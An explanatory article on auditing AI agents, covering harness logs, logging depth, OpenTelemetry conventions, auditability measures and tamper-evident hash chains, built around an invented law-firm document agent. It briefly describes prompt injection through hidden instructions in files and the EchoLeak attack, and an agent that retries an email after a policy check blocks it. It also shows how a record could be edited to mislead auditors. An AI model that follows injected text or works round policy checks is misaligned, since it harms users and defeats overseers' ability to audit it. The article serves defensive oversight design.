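# Audit surfaces for AI agents: logging depth, reconstructability of decisions and declared opacity

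## Agents, harnesses and the records they leave

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by acting on other systems, with little human direction between actions. Agents write and run code, buy things, move files and send email. Most run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email by itself, so ordinary code around it, called the harness, does the sending. In most agents, the harness also writes the log.

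Auditing an agent means establishing afterwards what it did, whether the rules allowed it, and who or what was responsible. This depends on records from several sources, which differ a good deal in what they contain and how far an outsider can rely on them.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a simple invented case that covers most of the subject. A firm runs a document agent that may read one matter folder (the papers on a single piece of client business), summarize it and email documents. The task involves one outside lawyer, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao wrote the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates how evidence fits together but provides no measurements.

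### One step of the agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The document agent would work in much the same way. Suppose a lawyer at the firm asks it to summarize the folder and send the result to outside counsel.

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model will receive. In Codex, the prompt contains standing instructions, definitions of the available tools and their arguments, a description of the agent's permissions, a few facts about the local environment, and then the user's message. The harness sends the prompt to the model provider's server, which runs the model on it. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.

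The document agent's first tool call would probably name a file-reading tool and a document in the folder. The document isn't opened until the harness carries out the call. The harness then adds the call and the document's text to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the server. With that text in its input, the model can produce another call, and eventually one that names an email tool, a recipient and an attachment. The cycle stops when the model returns a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that happens.

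Each call and each result is a small structured entry. In one of Bolin's examples, the entry for the call holds the tool name `shell`, the command `cat README.md` (which prints that file), a working directory and an identifier. A separate entry with the same identifier holds the output. All such entries, in order, form a trace, the record of the steps in one run.

Codex resends the whole history with every request because the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. The prompt at a given step is therefore the best evidence of what information the model had when it produced, say, the email call. But the harness does not hold the final prompt, because the provider's server assembles it from the request and controls the content of the system message. The harness also receives the model's reasoning only in part, as a readable summary and an encrypted block that the provider's server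 can open.

When the history of a long run grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, part of which is also encrypted. From then on, the model works from this condensed version. An examiner who has the full original conversation and assumes that the model had it too will overestimate the information available to the model.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction, with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The term "harness" comes from software testing, and what it covers is still debated. Some authors use "scaffolding" for much the same code. The exact boundary matters less to an auditor than the two jobs the harness combines. *The Hitchhiker's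 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns it both executing tool calls and logging every step, so the component whose actions may be disputed also produces the record of them.

### Where records arise

The harness can log more of a run than any other component, because it handles the user's request, the model's replies, and the tool calls and their results. In practice its log is often the only one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness was the sole writer of the record. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that produced it. A language model read the code and cited file and line for each verdict. A second model, from another vendor, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the other partial credit where the first had given none. The finding covers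 the frameworks as their developers publish them, and a company that deploys one can add other sources of evidence.

One such source is the model provider, whose servers receive every request and return every reply. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues compared the provider's stored copy of each call with a ledger they had kept outside the harness, and the two matched byte for byte. The provider's copy contains the email call that the model produced, and perhaps the harness's later report that the email went out, but no independent evidence that it was sent.

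The provider may also not keep its copy for long. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. Bolin explains that Codex resends its full history partly to accommodate such customers, since the provider then doesn't need to store the conversation. Under such an agreement, the firm's own log may be the only surviving copy of what passed between harness and model.

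The system on which an agent acts can also keep records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company operating an agent generally has access to all its outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. At the document firm, for example, every external email must pass through a mail gateway, which logs the delivery whether or not the agent's log mentions it. The gateway's entry can establish that a particular attachment went to a particular address, but not what the lawyer asked for.

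Many systems use an authorization server, a separate service that issues each permission as a grant and records it. Under a draft from the IETF (2026), the body that develops technical standards for the internet, users would explicitly delegate authority to an agent, and audit trails would record on whose behalf the agent acted. Zhao gives the document firm such a server and distinguishes its grants from the confirmations that a user clicks in the agent's chat window. The agent's own interface writes the confirmation, while the authorization server writes the grant, which can name the recipient and the exact document. An email may have a confirmation but no grant, and this difference matters a great deal for the evidence on the firm's March emails.

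So the firm has an agent log, a delivery log and a grant log, each from a different writer. Dai and colleagues use the term "second writer" for a party outside the harness that keeps its own account of a run, and both the gateway and the authorization server qualify. But all three logs belong to the firm, where different teams export them. They protect an auditor against errors and omissions by the agent and the team that runs it. They offer much less protection if the firm as a whole wants to mislead, and a record at the model provider or the recipient's mail system would then be more useful.

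### Three questions about a disputed email

The need for these records becomes clear when someone complains about what an agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed confidential information. Nian and colleagues ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

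Nian and colleagues limit the question of what happened to policy-relevant actions, which are those a rule may apply to: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handing tasks to other agents. Answering it therefore does not require a record of everything inside the model. For the document agent, the record must show at least which files it opened, what it sent and to whom.

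Judging compliance requires a precise rule, which a log of actions does not supply. For example, "a person approves every external email" does not specify whether a click in the chat window counts as approval, or whether a lawyer may approve ten emails at once. Two auditors with identical logs could reach opposite verdicts if they answered those questions differently.

Responsibility is often the hardest of the three to establish. An action may pass from a user to an agent, then to an add-on skill, a tool and an outside service, and a log that records only the last step identifies only the immediate executor. The document agent might have sent the wrong file because the lawyer's request was ambiguous, because the model made a mistake, or because a document in the folder contained text written to hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026),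 a study of how to secure a popular open-source agent, warns that injection and ordinary misoperation are difficult to tell apart afterwards without a trace of the steps that led to the action.

Nian and colleagues believe that these questions cannot be answered with confidence for most deployed agent systems today. That is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. It consists of published surveys of logging tools and a scan of six open-source projects that counted security flaws as a proxy for poor auditability. They examined no commercial deployment and, as they acknowledge, did not fully audit any system.

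Their vocabulary is useful even if one doubts the estimate. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is a property of a system that generates and keeps good enough evidence for that judgment and makes it available to the auditor. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what the agent did, comparing it with the policy and deciding who or what was responsible. A firm can thus have an auditable agent that nobody has ever audited, or commission an audit of a barely auditable agent from which the auditor will learn very little.

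Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) explains why auditability does not guarantee accountability. A trace can be exhaustive but unintelligible to the user, or inaccessible to the person the email harmed or to any body with the power to order a remedy. On this view, evidence serves accountability only when it is used in a procedure through which people can question an action and change its consequences. This standard is more demanding than that of Nian and colleagues, who require only a verdict and a responsible party. The two views are compatible as long as nobody offers better logs as a substitute for someone with authority to act on them.

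Observability is also distinct from auditability, and is the concept most easily confused with it because both use the same data. Engineers build it to find out why their software is slow or broken. A developer debugging the document agent wants timings, error messages and perhaps the prompt, and can usually trust the log because nobody has a motive to falsify it. An auditor may be working months later, for a party in dispute with the firm. Nian and colleagues give the example of a dashboard that records prompts and tool names but omits approvals, the caller's identity and the category of data involved, and has no protection against later changes. It could meet the developer's needs but leave the auditor unable to decide whether the email broke the rules.

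### The audit surface

Even an excellent log leaves out much of what an examiner needs. An agent's audit surface is everything about it that an outside examiner can inspect or test: its logs, configuration, documentation and any access to run the system again. The configuration shows what the agent could have done. If the document agent's tool list lets it email any address, that is useful to know, even though it proves nothing about a particular email.

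Ezell and colleagues reach a similarly broad list by working backwards from the possible causes of an incident. They ask for activity logs, for system documentation and access, and for information about the tools the agent used. One of their cases is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. Public advisories describe the attack but omit the details that would pinpoint why it worked. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning traces, documentation of Copilot's defenses and a history of changes to those defenses to find out. The log might show the malicious email going in and the data coming out, but it would not explain why the filter in between let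 the attack through.

Auditors need access to the system to test some explanations. Re-creating an incident can require the same model version, settings and harness code, which an outsider with only the log doesn't have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing of the companies that develop the most advanced models as third-party verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", including model internals, governance records and staff interviews. Such an audit examines a whole company, whereas the one Nian and colleagues describe examines a single run. A disputed email would seldom justify interviewing the model's developers, but the comparison shows that the audit surface depends on who the auditor is and the terms of their access, as well as on what information exists.

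Chan and colleagues set out much of this agenda in 2024, when, by their own account, agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks. They assessed three ways to provide "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. Identifiers would mark an agent's requests so that a bank or website could recognize them. Real-time monitoring would flag or block problematic behavior as it occurred, without necessarily storing anything. Activity logs would record inputs and outputs for later investigation. Chan and colleagues did not recommend adopting these measures immediately, partly because a detailed log of an agent's activity can also reveal in detail what its user does.

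Two years later, the idea had moved from a list of options to a stated principle. A scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and a companion volume on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks. One is auditability, which means that authorized parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Under this principle, developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, and organizations that deploy agents should protect those logs from tampering. Where several agents work together, the operator of the layer that coordinates them has to keep their trails coherent. The contributors call their findings exploratory because practice in the field is still new. The principle goes further than the scheme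 of Nian and colleagues in covering an agent's decisions as well as its policy-relevant actions.

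## What each depth of logging records and leaves out

How much the firm recorded about each step of the run is the first limit on what an auditor can establish about the document agent's email. This logging depth ranges from a note that a call took place to the full text of every message and data from inside the model. A deeper log generally lets the auditor answer more questions, but it takes more storage, holds more confidential material and can slow the agent down.

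No standard scale of logging depth exists. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) sorts agent logs into operational, cognitive and contextual records. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies and compares logging methods partly by five kinds of content: execution context, inputs and results, runtime metadata, reasoning, and permissions. Neither scheme ranks its categories from shallow to deep. The table below uses a working arrangement of six levels, ordered roughly by how much of a run each one exposes. Real logs often skip a level or hold only part of it.

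| Depth | What the log holds | A question it settles | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration only | Tool list, permissions, standing instructions | Could the agent email any address? | Did it email anyone? |
| Call metadata | Model name, token counts, times | Was the agent running when the email went out? | What did it do? |
| Actions | Tool calls with arguments and results | Which address and attachment did the email call name? | What had the model read by then? |
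| Full contents | Prompts, retrieved documents, outputs | Did a file with hidden instructions reach the model? | Did a person approve the email? |
| Lifecycle events | Retries, blocked attempts, fallbacks, approvals, handoffs | Was the email a second attempt after a block? | Which exact version of the model produced the call? |
| Model-side data | Exact version, sampling settings, token probabilities, reasoning text, activations | Did the provider change the model between two runs? | Why did the model choose that recipient? |

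### From configuration to model internals

Configuration takes little storage and can rule out some actions. If the document agent had no email tool on the day in question, and no other tool that could reach a mail server, it did not send the email. But the auditor needs the configuration from that day, and many systems keep only the current one.

Call metadata is mostly useful for timing and cost, but providers can differ in how they count tokens, the words or pieces of words used to measure text. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, notes that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes cached text, while Anthropic's main count leaves it out. Two nearly identical calls can therefore have very different input token counts. Wang and colleagues note more generally that records with a uniform structure do not necessarily have the same meaning.

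A log of actions can settle many simple disputes if it includes each action's arguments. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can tell whose information the call exposed.

An auditor who suspects prompt injection has to read the text that reached the model, because the email call looks the same whether the instruction came from the lawyer or from a hidden line in a file. Even a complete set of prompts may not show that a person approved the email, because approval can happen in a separate window whose contents are never sent to the model.

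Lifecycle events fill that gap. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second attempt. A log of only the successful steps would contain a database query followed by an email. From that log, an auditor couldn't tell whether the email was routine or a retry that got around the policy check.

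Existing logs are weak at this level. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor for rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action.

Shah and Kathrotia also consider what happens when a harness moves information, for example by condensing a long conversation or saving a note to the agent's long-term memory. They cite a benchmark in which methods for condensing conversations kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. Suppose the lawyer wrote at the start of a long task that nothing should go to the client's former counsel, and the harness dropped that line when it shortened the history. A log of actions would make it look as if the model had ignored the instruction, although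 the model no longer had it. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record which constraints survived each condensation, along with a pointer to the full transcript.

They tested a logging layer of this kind on 240 runs with planted faults, and it caught violations that logs of tool calls and lifecycle events missed. They designed both the faults and the records, so the result probably overstates how well the method works. The underlying problem is still real, and few of the logs discussed here would reveal it.

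Model-side data is the deepest level of logging and the hardest to get. Sampling settings control how randomly the model picks each token, and token probabilities indicate how close it came to picking a different one. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while producing its output. A company that uses a model on a provider's servers normally has no access to activations and may receive only part of the reasoning text, as Codex does. Reasoning text can also be a poor guide to what produced the output, so even the full text might not explain the choice of recipient.

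Wang and colleagues found that logs in the methods they surveyed commonly include inputs, outputs and runtime metadata, but less often include reasoning or permissions. They say this is because software can observe a call and its result directly, whereas someone has to build in the link between an action and the permission behind it.

A detailed log is also of little use if it isn't kept. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, where developers can read only a rolling window of free-text log lines and have no searchable history. If a complaint arrives after the relevant lines have left the window, developers can no longer look them up.

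### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats for monitoring software, and its conventions for generative AI are the closest thing to a shared standard for agent logs. They list the details a log can hold about each operation, such as a model call or a tool call. The entry for one operation is called a span, and linked spans make up a trace.

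OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the type of operation, the provider's name and, if available, the model's name. They recommend token counts, the reason the model stopped, and sampling settings such as temperature. Prompts, outputs, system instructions and retrieved documents are opt-in, so a log leaves them out unless the developer turns them on. For a tool call, they recommend the tool's name and an identifier, but the arguments and result are opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the agent's name, version and conversation identifier where these exist, and also leave message contents opt-in.

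With these defaults, the document firm's trace would contain an entry called something like `execute_tool send_email`, with a time and an identifier but not the recipient or the attachment. The firm would have call metadata and a few pieces of model-side data, but would be missing most of what the table lists between them.

The defaults make sense for the engineers who mainly use these traces. OpenTelemetry gives storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access controls as reasons to leave contents out. Developers who need the contents can put them directly on the spans, which suits testing environments, or store them elsewhere and put a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with sensitive data or large volumes. External storage is also better for auditing, because a firm can give its engineers the trace and reserve the contents for investigators.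 But if the references break or the external store deletes the contents before the trace expires, the auditor has only the metadata.

The conventions' published list of operation types covers model calls, tool calls, retrieval, and creating or invoking an agent, but has no type for some lifecycle events, such as approvals and blocked attempts. A firm can add its own entries for these, though another firm's auditor would have to learn what they mean. Holloran also notes that a single span should cover a model call together with its automatic retries. Engineers can then accurately measure the delay a user experienced, but they can't tell from the span alone how many attempts there were.

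These conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release as of August 21. On December 4, Holloran found everything in the repository still marked "Development", with content capture off by default. Names can change while the conventions have that status. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so an auditor searching logs from before and after the change may have to look for both. Later versions added details of tool calls, entries for document retrieval and a count of reasoning tokens.

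Adoption is growing anyway. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. Growing adoption makes the choice of defaults more important, because many companies will probably never change them.

### Scoring a log against a verdict

A firm could turn on every option and still not know whether its log is good enough. Nian and colleagues approach this by working backwards from what an auditor has to deliver, which they write as a verdict with five parts:

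V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, and ν (nu) is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy. The responsible component or chain of components is r, and σ (sigma) is the protection on the supporting record, such as a hash chain that exposes later changes. Each part needs its own evidence, so a log can support some parts of the verdict but not others.

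Nian and colleagues then define measures for the evidence. Five of them concern how much the log contains:

- Action coverage rate is the number of policy-relevant actions that left at least one usable field in the record, divided by the number that took place.
- Record fidelity covers only the actions that appear in the record. For each one, it takes the fraction of the fields needed to reconstruct the action's outward effect that the record actually contains, and then averages these fractions.
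- Lifecycle phase coverage is the number of phases that the record reveals, divided by the number that occurred. A phase is an unbroken series of steps of the same kind, such as drafting or waiting for approval.
- Gap burden is the total length of the phases that the record misses, measured either in steps or in time.
- Structural policy decidability rate is the fraction of rules for which the record supports a finding of compliance or violation. "Structural" limits it to rules that a machine can check.

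Suppose the document agent sends ten emails in a week, and the log has entries for nine of them. The action coverage rate is 9/10, or 0.9. Suppose reconstructing an email requires five fields: the sending account, the recipient, the attachment, the time and the approval. The nine entries should contain 45 fields in total. If they contain 36, record fidelity is 36/45, or 0.8. The unlogged email lowers coverage but doesn't affect fidelity. Across all ten emails, the firm has 36 of the 50 fields it needs, or 72%.

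Dividing the totals works here only because every email needs the same number of fields. Record fidelity is an average across actions, so a minor action that needs two fields counts as much as a complicated one that needs ten. If the minor action had both its fields and the complicated one had two of its ten, record fidelity would be the average of 1 and 0.2, which is 0.6. Dividing the four fields present by the twelve required would give 0.33.

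Phase coverage is paired with gap burden for a similar reason. If a run has ten phases and the log misses one, phase coverage is 0.9 whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand, but gap burden is 1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

An auditor usually can't calculate some of these measures from the log. Coverage requires the number of emails actually sent, and a log with nine entries doesn't show whether there was a tenth email. The document firm could get the number from its mail gateway, but many actions have no such independent count. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases, where a missing approval entry could mean that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but treat the question as open.

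They consider a run auditable when its scores meet thresholds chosen for the particular deployment, but offer no guidance on what the thresholds should be. A threshold for record fidelity seems unlikely to be enough by itself. In the example, nine fields are missing across nine entries. They could be scattered, such as a time in one entry and an attachment in another, or they could be the recipient in every entry. Record fidelity is 0.8 in both cases, but in the second, no one can tell from the log where any of the emails went.

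### Why one missing field can defeat a whole class of rules

The log does not record who received the document agent's emails. If nothing else differed, the log for a week in which they all went to the outside lawyer on the matter would be the same as for a week in which one went to opposing counsel.

The two weeks leave identical logs, so any method that a person or program applies to the log alone must return the same finding for both. But the agent followed the rule "send documents only to the outside lawyer" in one week and broke it in the other. A finding of either compliance or violation would be wrong for one of the weeks, so the only defensible finding is "undecidable". Logging more events doesn't help unless one of them contains a recipient.

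Nian and colleagues state this as a formal proposition. If a rule requires a field that is absent from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, then the rule is undecidable from that record. The proof takes only a few lines because they define a decidable rule as one whose required fields are all recoverable. They call the proposition "not a deep result", but it is useful for log design. Choosing which fields to record comes before deciding how much to record, because no later analysis can restore a field that nobody recorded and that left no other trace.

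One missing field can prevent an auditor from checking several rules. Suppose the firm has four rules: documents go only to the outside lawyer, a person approves every external email, attachments come only from the matter folder, and no email goes out at night. The auditor needs the recipient's address to check the first rule, and also to check the second, because the address shows which emails were external. If the log lacks only that field, the auditor can still check the other two rules, and the decidability rate is 2/4, or 0.5.

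The formal definition is a little too strict in some cases. A missing field prevents a verdict only when the verdict depends on that field. If the log contains an approval for every email, internal or external, the approval rule is satisfied no matter who the recipients were. The proposition also applies only to a particular record. If the mail gateway kept the addresses and the auditor can match its entries to the agent's, the combined record may be enough for a verdict even when the agent's log alone is not.

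This is a good test for any proposed log format. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, recommends that each entry include a timestamp, identifiers for the trace, agent and session, the type of operation, the rationale for the decision, and the outcome. These fields are sensible, but none is specifically for a tool's arguments. A firm that logged exactly these fields would know the recipient only if it appeared in the rationale or the outcome. It would do better to write down its rules first, list the fields each one needs, and then design the log.

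This method cannot check some rules at all. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. Even when the log contains every word, deciding whether a paragraph breaks this rule requires judging its meaning.

### Storage, personal data and secrets

The most obvious drawback of a deep log is its size. Full prompts take up an especially large amount of space because each one repeats the history of the run so far. If a run has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the new material comes to 100,000 tokens, but the prompts together contain about 5 million. A harness can avoid most of this repetition by storing each new entry once and rebuilding the prompts when someone needs them. It must then also record every condensation of the history, or the rebuilt prompts will be wrong.

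Operators also reduce storage through sampling and truncation, both of which can remove evidence. With sampling, the monitoring system keeps only some traces. A random tenth is enough to measure average delay, but the firm would have records of only about one email in ten. OpenTelemetry recommends that any mechanism for uploading contents to external storage run regardless of the sampling decision, which would let operators keep all contents while discarding most traces. Truncation can occur when a long prompt exceeds the monitoring system's size limit, and the text cut off could include the injected instruction.

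AWS recommends keeping debugging data for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years, depending on what the law requires. This saves a lot of money, but the outcome of an audit can depend on how someone classified the data. If the document firm treats full prompts as debugging data and a complaint arrives three weeks after the email, the prompts will already have been deleted.

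Deep logs also create a second copy of sensitive information. The document agent's prompts contain confidential papers, and Holloran warns that a company's monitoring vendor probably has looser access controls than its database. Passwords and access keys can also end up in the log, including in the reasoning text, which AWS warns about. An attacker who gets into a complete log may be able to take this information without attacking the agent.

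The usual remedy is to remove personal data before it reaches storage, a point AWS calls "the only reliable place to do it". However, email addresses are personal data, so a filter that strips all of them would remove the recipient from every entry, and the firm could not check the rule it most needs to check.

As a partial solution, Shah and Kathrotia propose storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes and keeping the full text that reviewers need in a separate encrypted or access-controlled store. A keyed hash uses a secret key to turn text into a code, and the same text and key always give the same code. The firm could apply this to addresses as well. An auditor could then confirm that the address in an email entry was the same as the one in the corresponding approval by comparing their codes, without seeing either address. The auditor could not determine from the code alone whether the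 address was outside the firm, so the log would need a separate field for that. Nian and colleagues list similar techniques but say they have not established which ones preserve enough detail for an audit.

OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding logging to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plan and the code.

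### Delay

Logging delays each action less than one might expect. Nian and colleagues report measurements from Aegis, a tool some of them built that sits between the model's tool call and the software that carries it out. Aegis extracts the text of the call, checks it for signs of risk, applies the firm's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. The same process produces the record.

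Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. These times include extracting the text, a round trip to the Aegis service, the risk check and the policy check, but not the time a person takes to review a held call. At the median delay, 100 tool calls would add less than a second to a run, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, according to Nian and colleagues. The delay figures come from the tool's own developers, so independent measurements would be welcome.

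The delay depends heavily on when the system counts an entry as recorded. It can continue once the entry is in memory, or wait until the entry is safely on disk. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies a service that always waits, and that returns no decision on a tool call if it can't save the record. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer organization could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second before delays became too long, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so the exact rate is a poor guide to performance on other machines.

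A service can handle requests much faster if it doesn't wait for each record to be saved to disk. Shaw cites a prototype by another researcher, Beshane, that handled about 27,000 requests per second when it buffered its records, but only about 240 when it saved each one to disk first. However, a crash can erase the most recent buffered entries. When Shaw configured the database to confirm records before saving them and then crashed it, it lost seven decisions over five runs that the service had already returned. The document firm sends so few emails that it has no reason to take this risk, but a company running thousands of agents might be tempted to.

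Waiting for the record can leave the log with decisions for calls that never ran. In Shaw's tests with deliberate faults, the service saved 4,548 decisions that reached the client only after its two-second deadline, and another 287 for requests that never got an answer. A client set to refuse calls when no answer arrives in time would not have run them, but the log would still contain a decision for each one. An entry saying that the service allowed an email therefore doesn't prove that the agent sent it, so the log needs a separate entry for the result.

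## Tamper-evident logs and records kept by a second party

Even a log with every necessary field is poor evidence if someone could have changed it afterwards. For example, if the document agent's email went to opposing counsel, someone at the firm might want to replace the address in the log with the outside lawyer's. Cryptographers worked out decades ago how to make such an edit detectable, and their methods require little computation. But these methods only protect a record after it is created, so they can't ensure that it was accurate to begin with.

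### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share a code. In a hash chain, the code for each log entry depends on both the entry and the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. If the document agent's log has three entries, the harness calculates h(1) from h(0) and the first entry, h(2) from h(1) and the second, and h(3) from h(2) and the third. The codes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

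| Entry | Hash in the original log | Hash if entry 2 names the outside lawyer instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened the settlement draft | 7c1f | 7c1f |
| 2. Emailed it to opposing counsel | a90b | e413 |
| 3. Finished | 52de | 08b7 |

Now someone changes only the recipient in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets e413, but the log contains a90b. If the person also replaces a90b with e413, the mismatch moves to the third hash, which comes out as 08b7 instead of 52de.

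A person who can edit one entry can often edit the whole file. If they also replace both hashes, the chain is consistent again and the auditor sees nothing wrong. To catch this, the auditor needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of the original final hash, 52de, kept somewhere the editor couldn't reach. One hash is enough to protect the whole log up to that point, since h(3) depends on every earlier entry. The firm could send a checkpoint to its outside lawyer every evening, or to a public timestamping service, without disclosing the log itself. Entries written since the last checkpoint could still be changed without detection.

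### Signatures, keys and outside auditors

A digital signature adds evidence of who produced a hash. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signature on h(3) covers all three entries. But if the harness holds the private key, whoever controls the harness can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect old log entries on a machine that an attacker might take over. The machine uses a secret key to authenticate each entry, then runs the key through a hash function to get the next key and destroys the old one. Reversing the hash function is impractical, so an attacker who seizes the machine after entry 100 gets the key for entry 101 but can't recover the keys for the first hundred. A trusted machine elsewhere stores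 the first key, from which it can calculate all the others and check the log.

The attacker can still delete old entries, but the trusted machine will discover this the next time it communicates with the logging machine. An earlier version of the work, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, lets the designer choose how often the two machines communicate. The logging machine should report more often if break-ins are expected more often.

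In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the keeper of the log may be dishonest from the start. The keeper could show different versions to different auditors, or go back to an earlier point and continue from there as if the later entries had never existed. Each version would have a valid chain.

Crosby and Wallach propose that the logger sign a new checkpoint every time it adds an event. Outside auditors collect these checkpoints, compare them, and demand proof that each later one extends the earlier ones. This works only if at least one auditor is honest and somebody does the checking, because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, nobody can detect tampering in a log that is never examined.

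With an ordinary chain, such checks can require a lot of data. Crosby and Wallach therefore arrange the hashes in a tree. Each event is a leaf, each branching point holds a hash of the two hashes below it, and the hash at the root covers every event. To prove that an event is in the log, the logger supplies only the hashes an auditor needs to calculate the path from that leaf to the root. For a log of 80 million events, the path has about 27 steps and the proof takes 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a classic hash chain. The tree also lets a firm delete old events on an agreed schedule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would suit firms that must limit how long they keep client data.

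### Two scales of protection

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of an agent's record in four levels. The table's last column adds what can still go wrong at each level.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No way to verify the record | Anyone with write access can change it unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | No cryptographic link exposes a changed entry |
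| 2: hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it | Someone with full access can recalculate the chain if no outsider has a checkpoint |
| 3: signed | A third party can check signatures on entries or batches | Whoever holds the key can sign a new version |

The researchers who built Aegis found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. Overhead is probably not the main reason so few have them, since Aegis produces signed and chained records while adding only a few milliseconds to each call.

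A firm can't reach a higher level retroactively. If anyone could edit the log from Monday onwards and the firm signs it on Friday, the signature shows only that the log hasn't changed since Friday. A firm therefore gains very little by signing its logs after it receives a complaint.

The four levels don't take into account who wrote the record. Dai and colleagues use a different scale, with five rungs:

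- Rung 0 is no durable record, or one that the harness rewrites or deletes in normal operation.
- Rung 1 is an append-only record with a single writer, including one with a checksum or hash chain that the harness calculates itself.
- Rung 2 adds a second writer outside the harness and a comparison of the two records.
- Rung 3 adds an outside checkpoint for the second record.
- Rung 4 is a ledger kept by several parties.

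A harness that chained and signed its own log would reach the top of the first scale but only rung 1 of the second. Signatures protect against an intruder or an employee who doesn't have the key, but in a dispute with the firm that runs the harness, the number of independent writers matters more.

Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks and scored each on its main session record, placing fourteen on rung 0 and two on rung 1. Two of the frameworks on rung 0, cline and moatless-tools, also keep a separate append-only audit log. Only three of the sixteen have any durable log meant for auditing, and one of those three uses a checksum. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, which excludes products such as Claude Code, so some closed products may do better.

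### A valid chain over a false record

A hash chain covers only the entries it receives. If the harness never writes an entry for the email to opposing counsel, the log goes straight from opening the draft to finishing, and both hashes are correct. The chain is also valid if the harness records the wrong address when it sends the email. Giving checkpoints to ten outsiders wouldn't help, because all ten would receive a hash of the false record. A chain can therefore support the claim that nobody has changed a record since it was written (its integrity), but not the claim that the record is complete.

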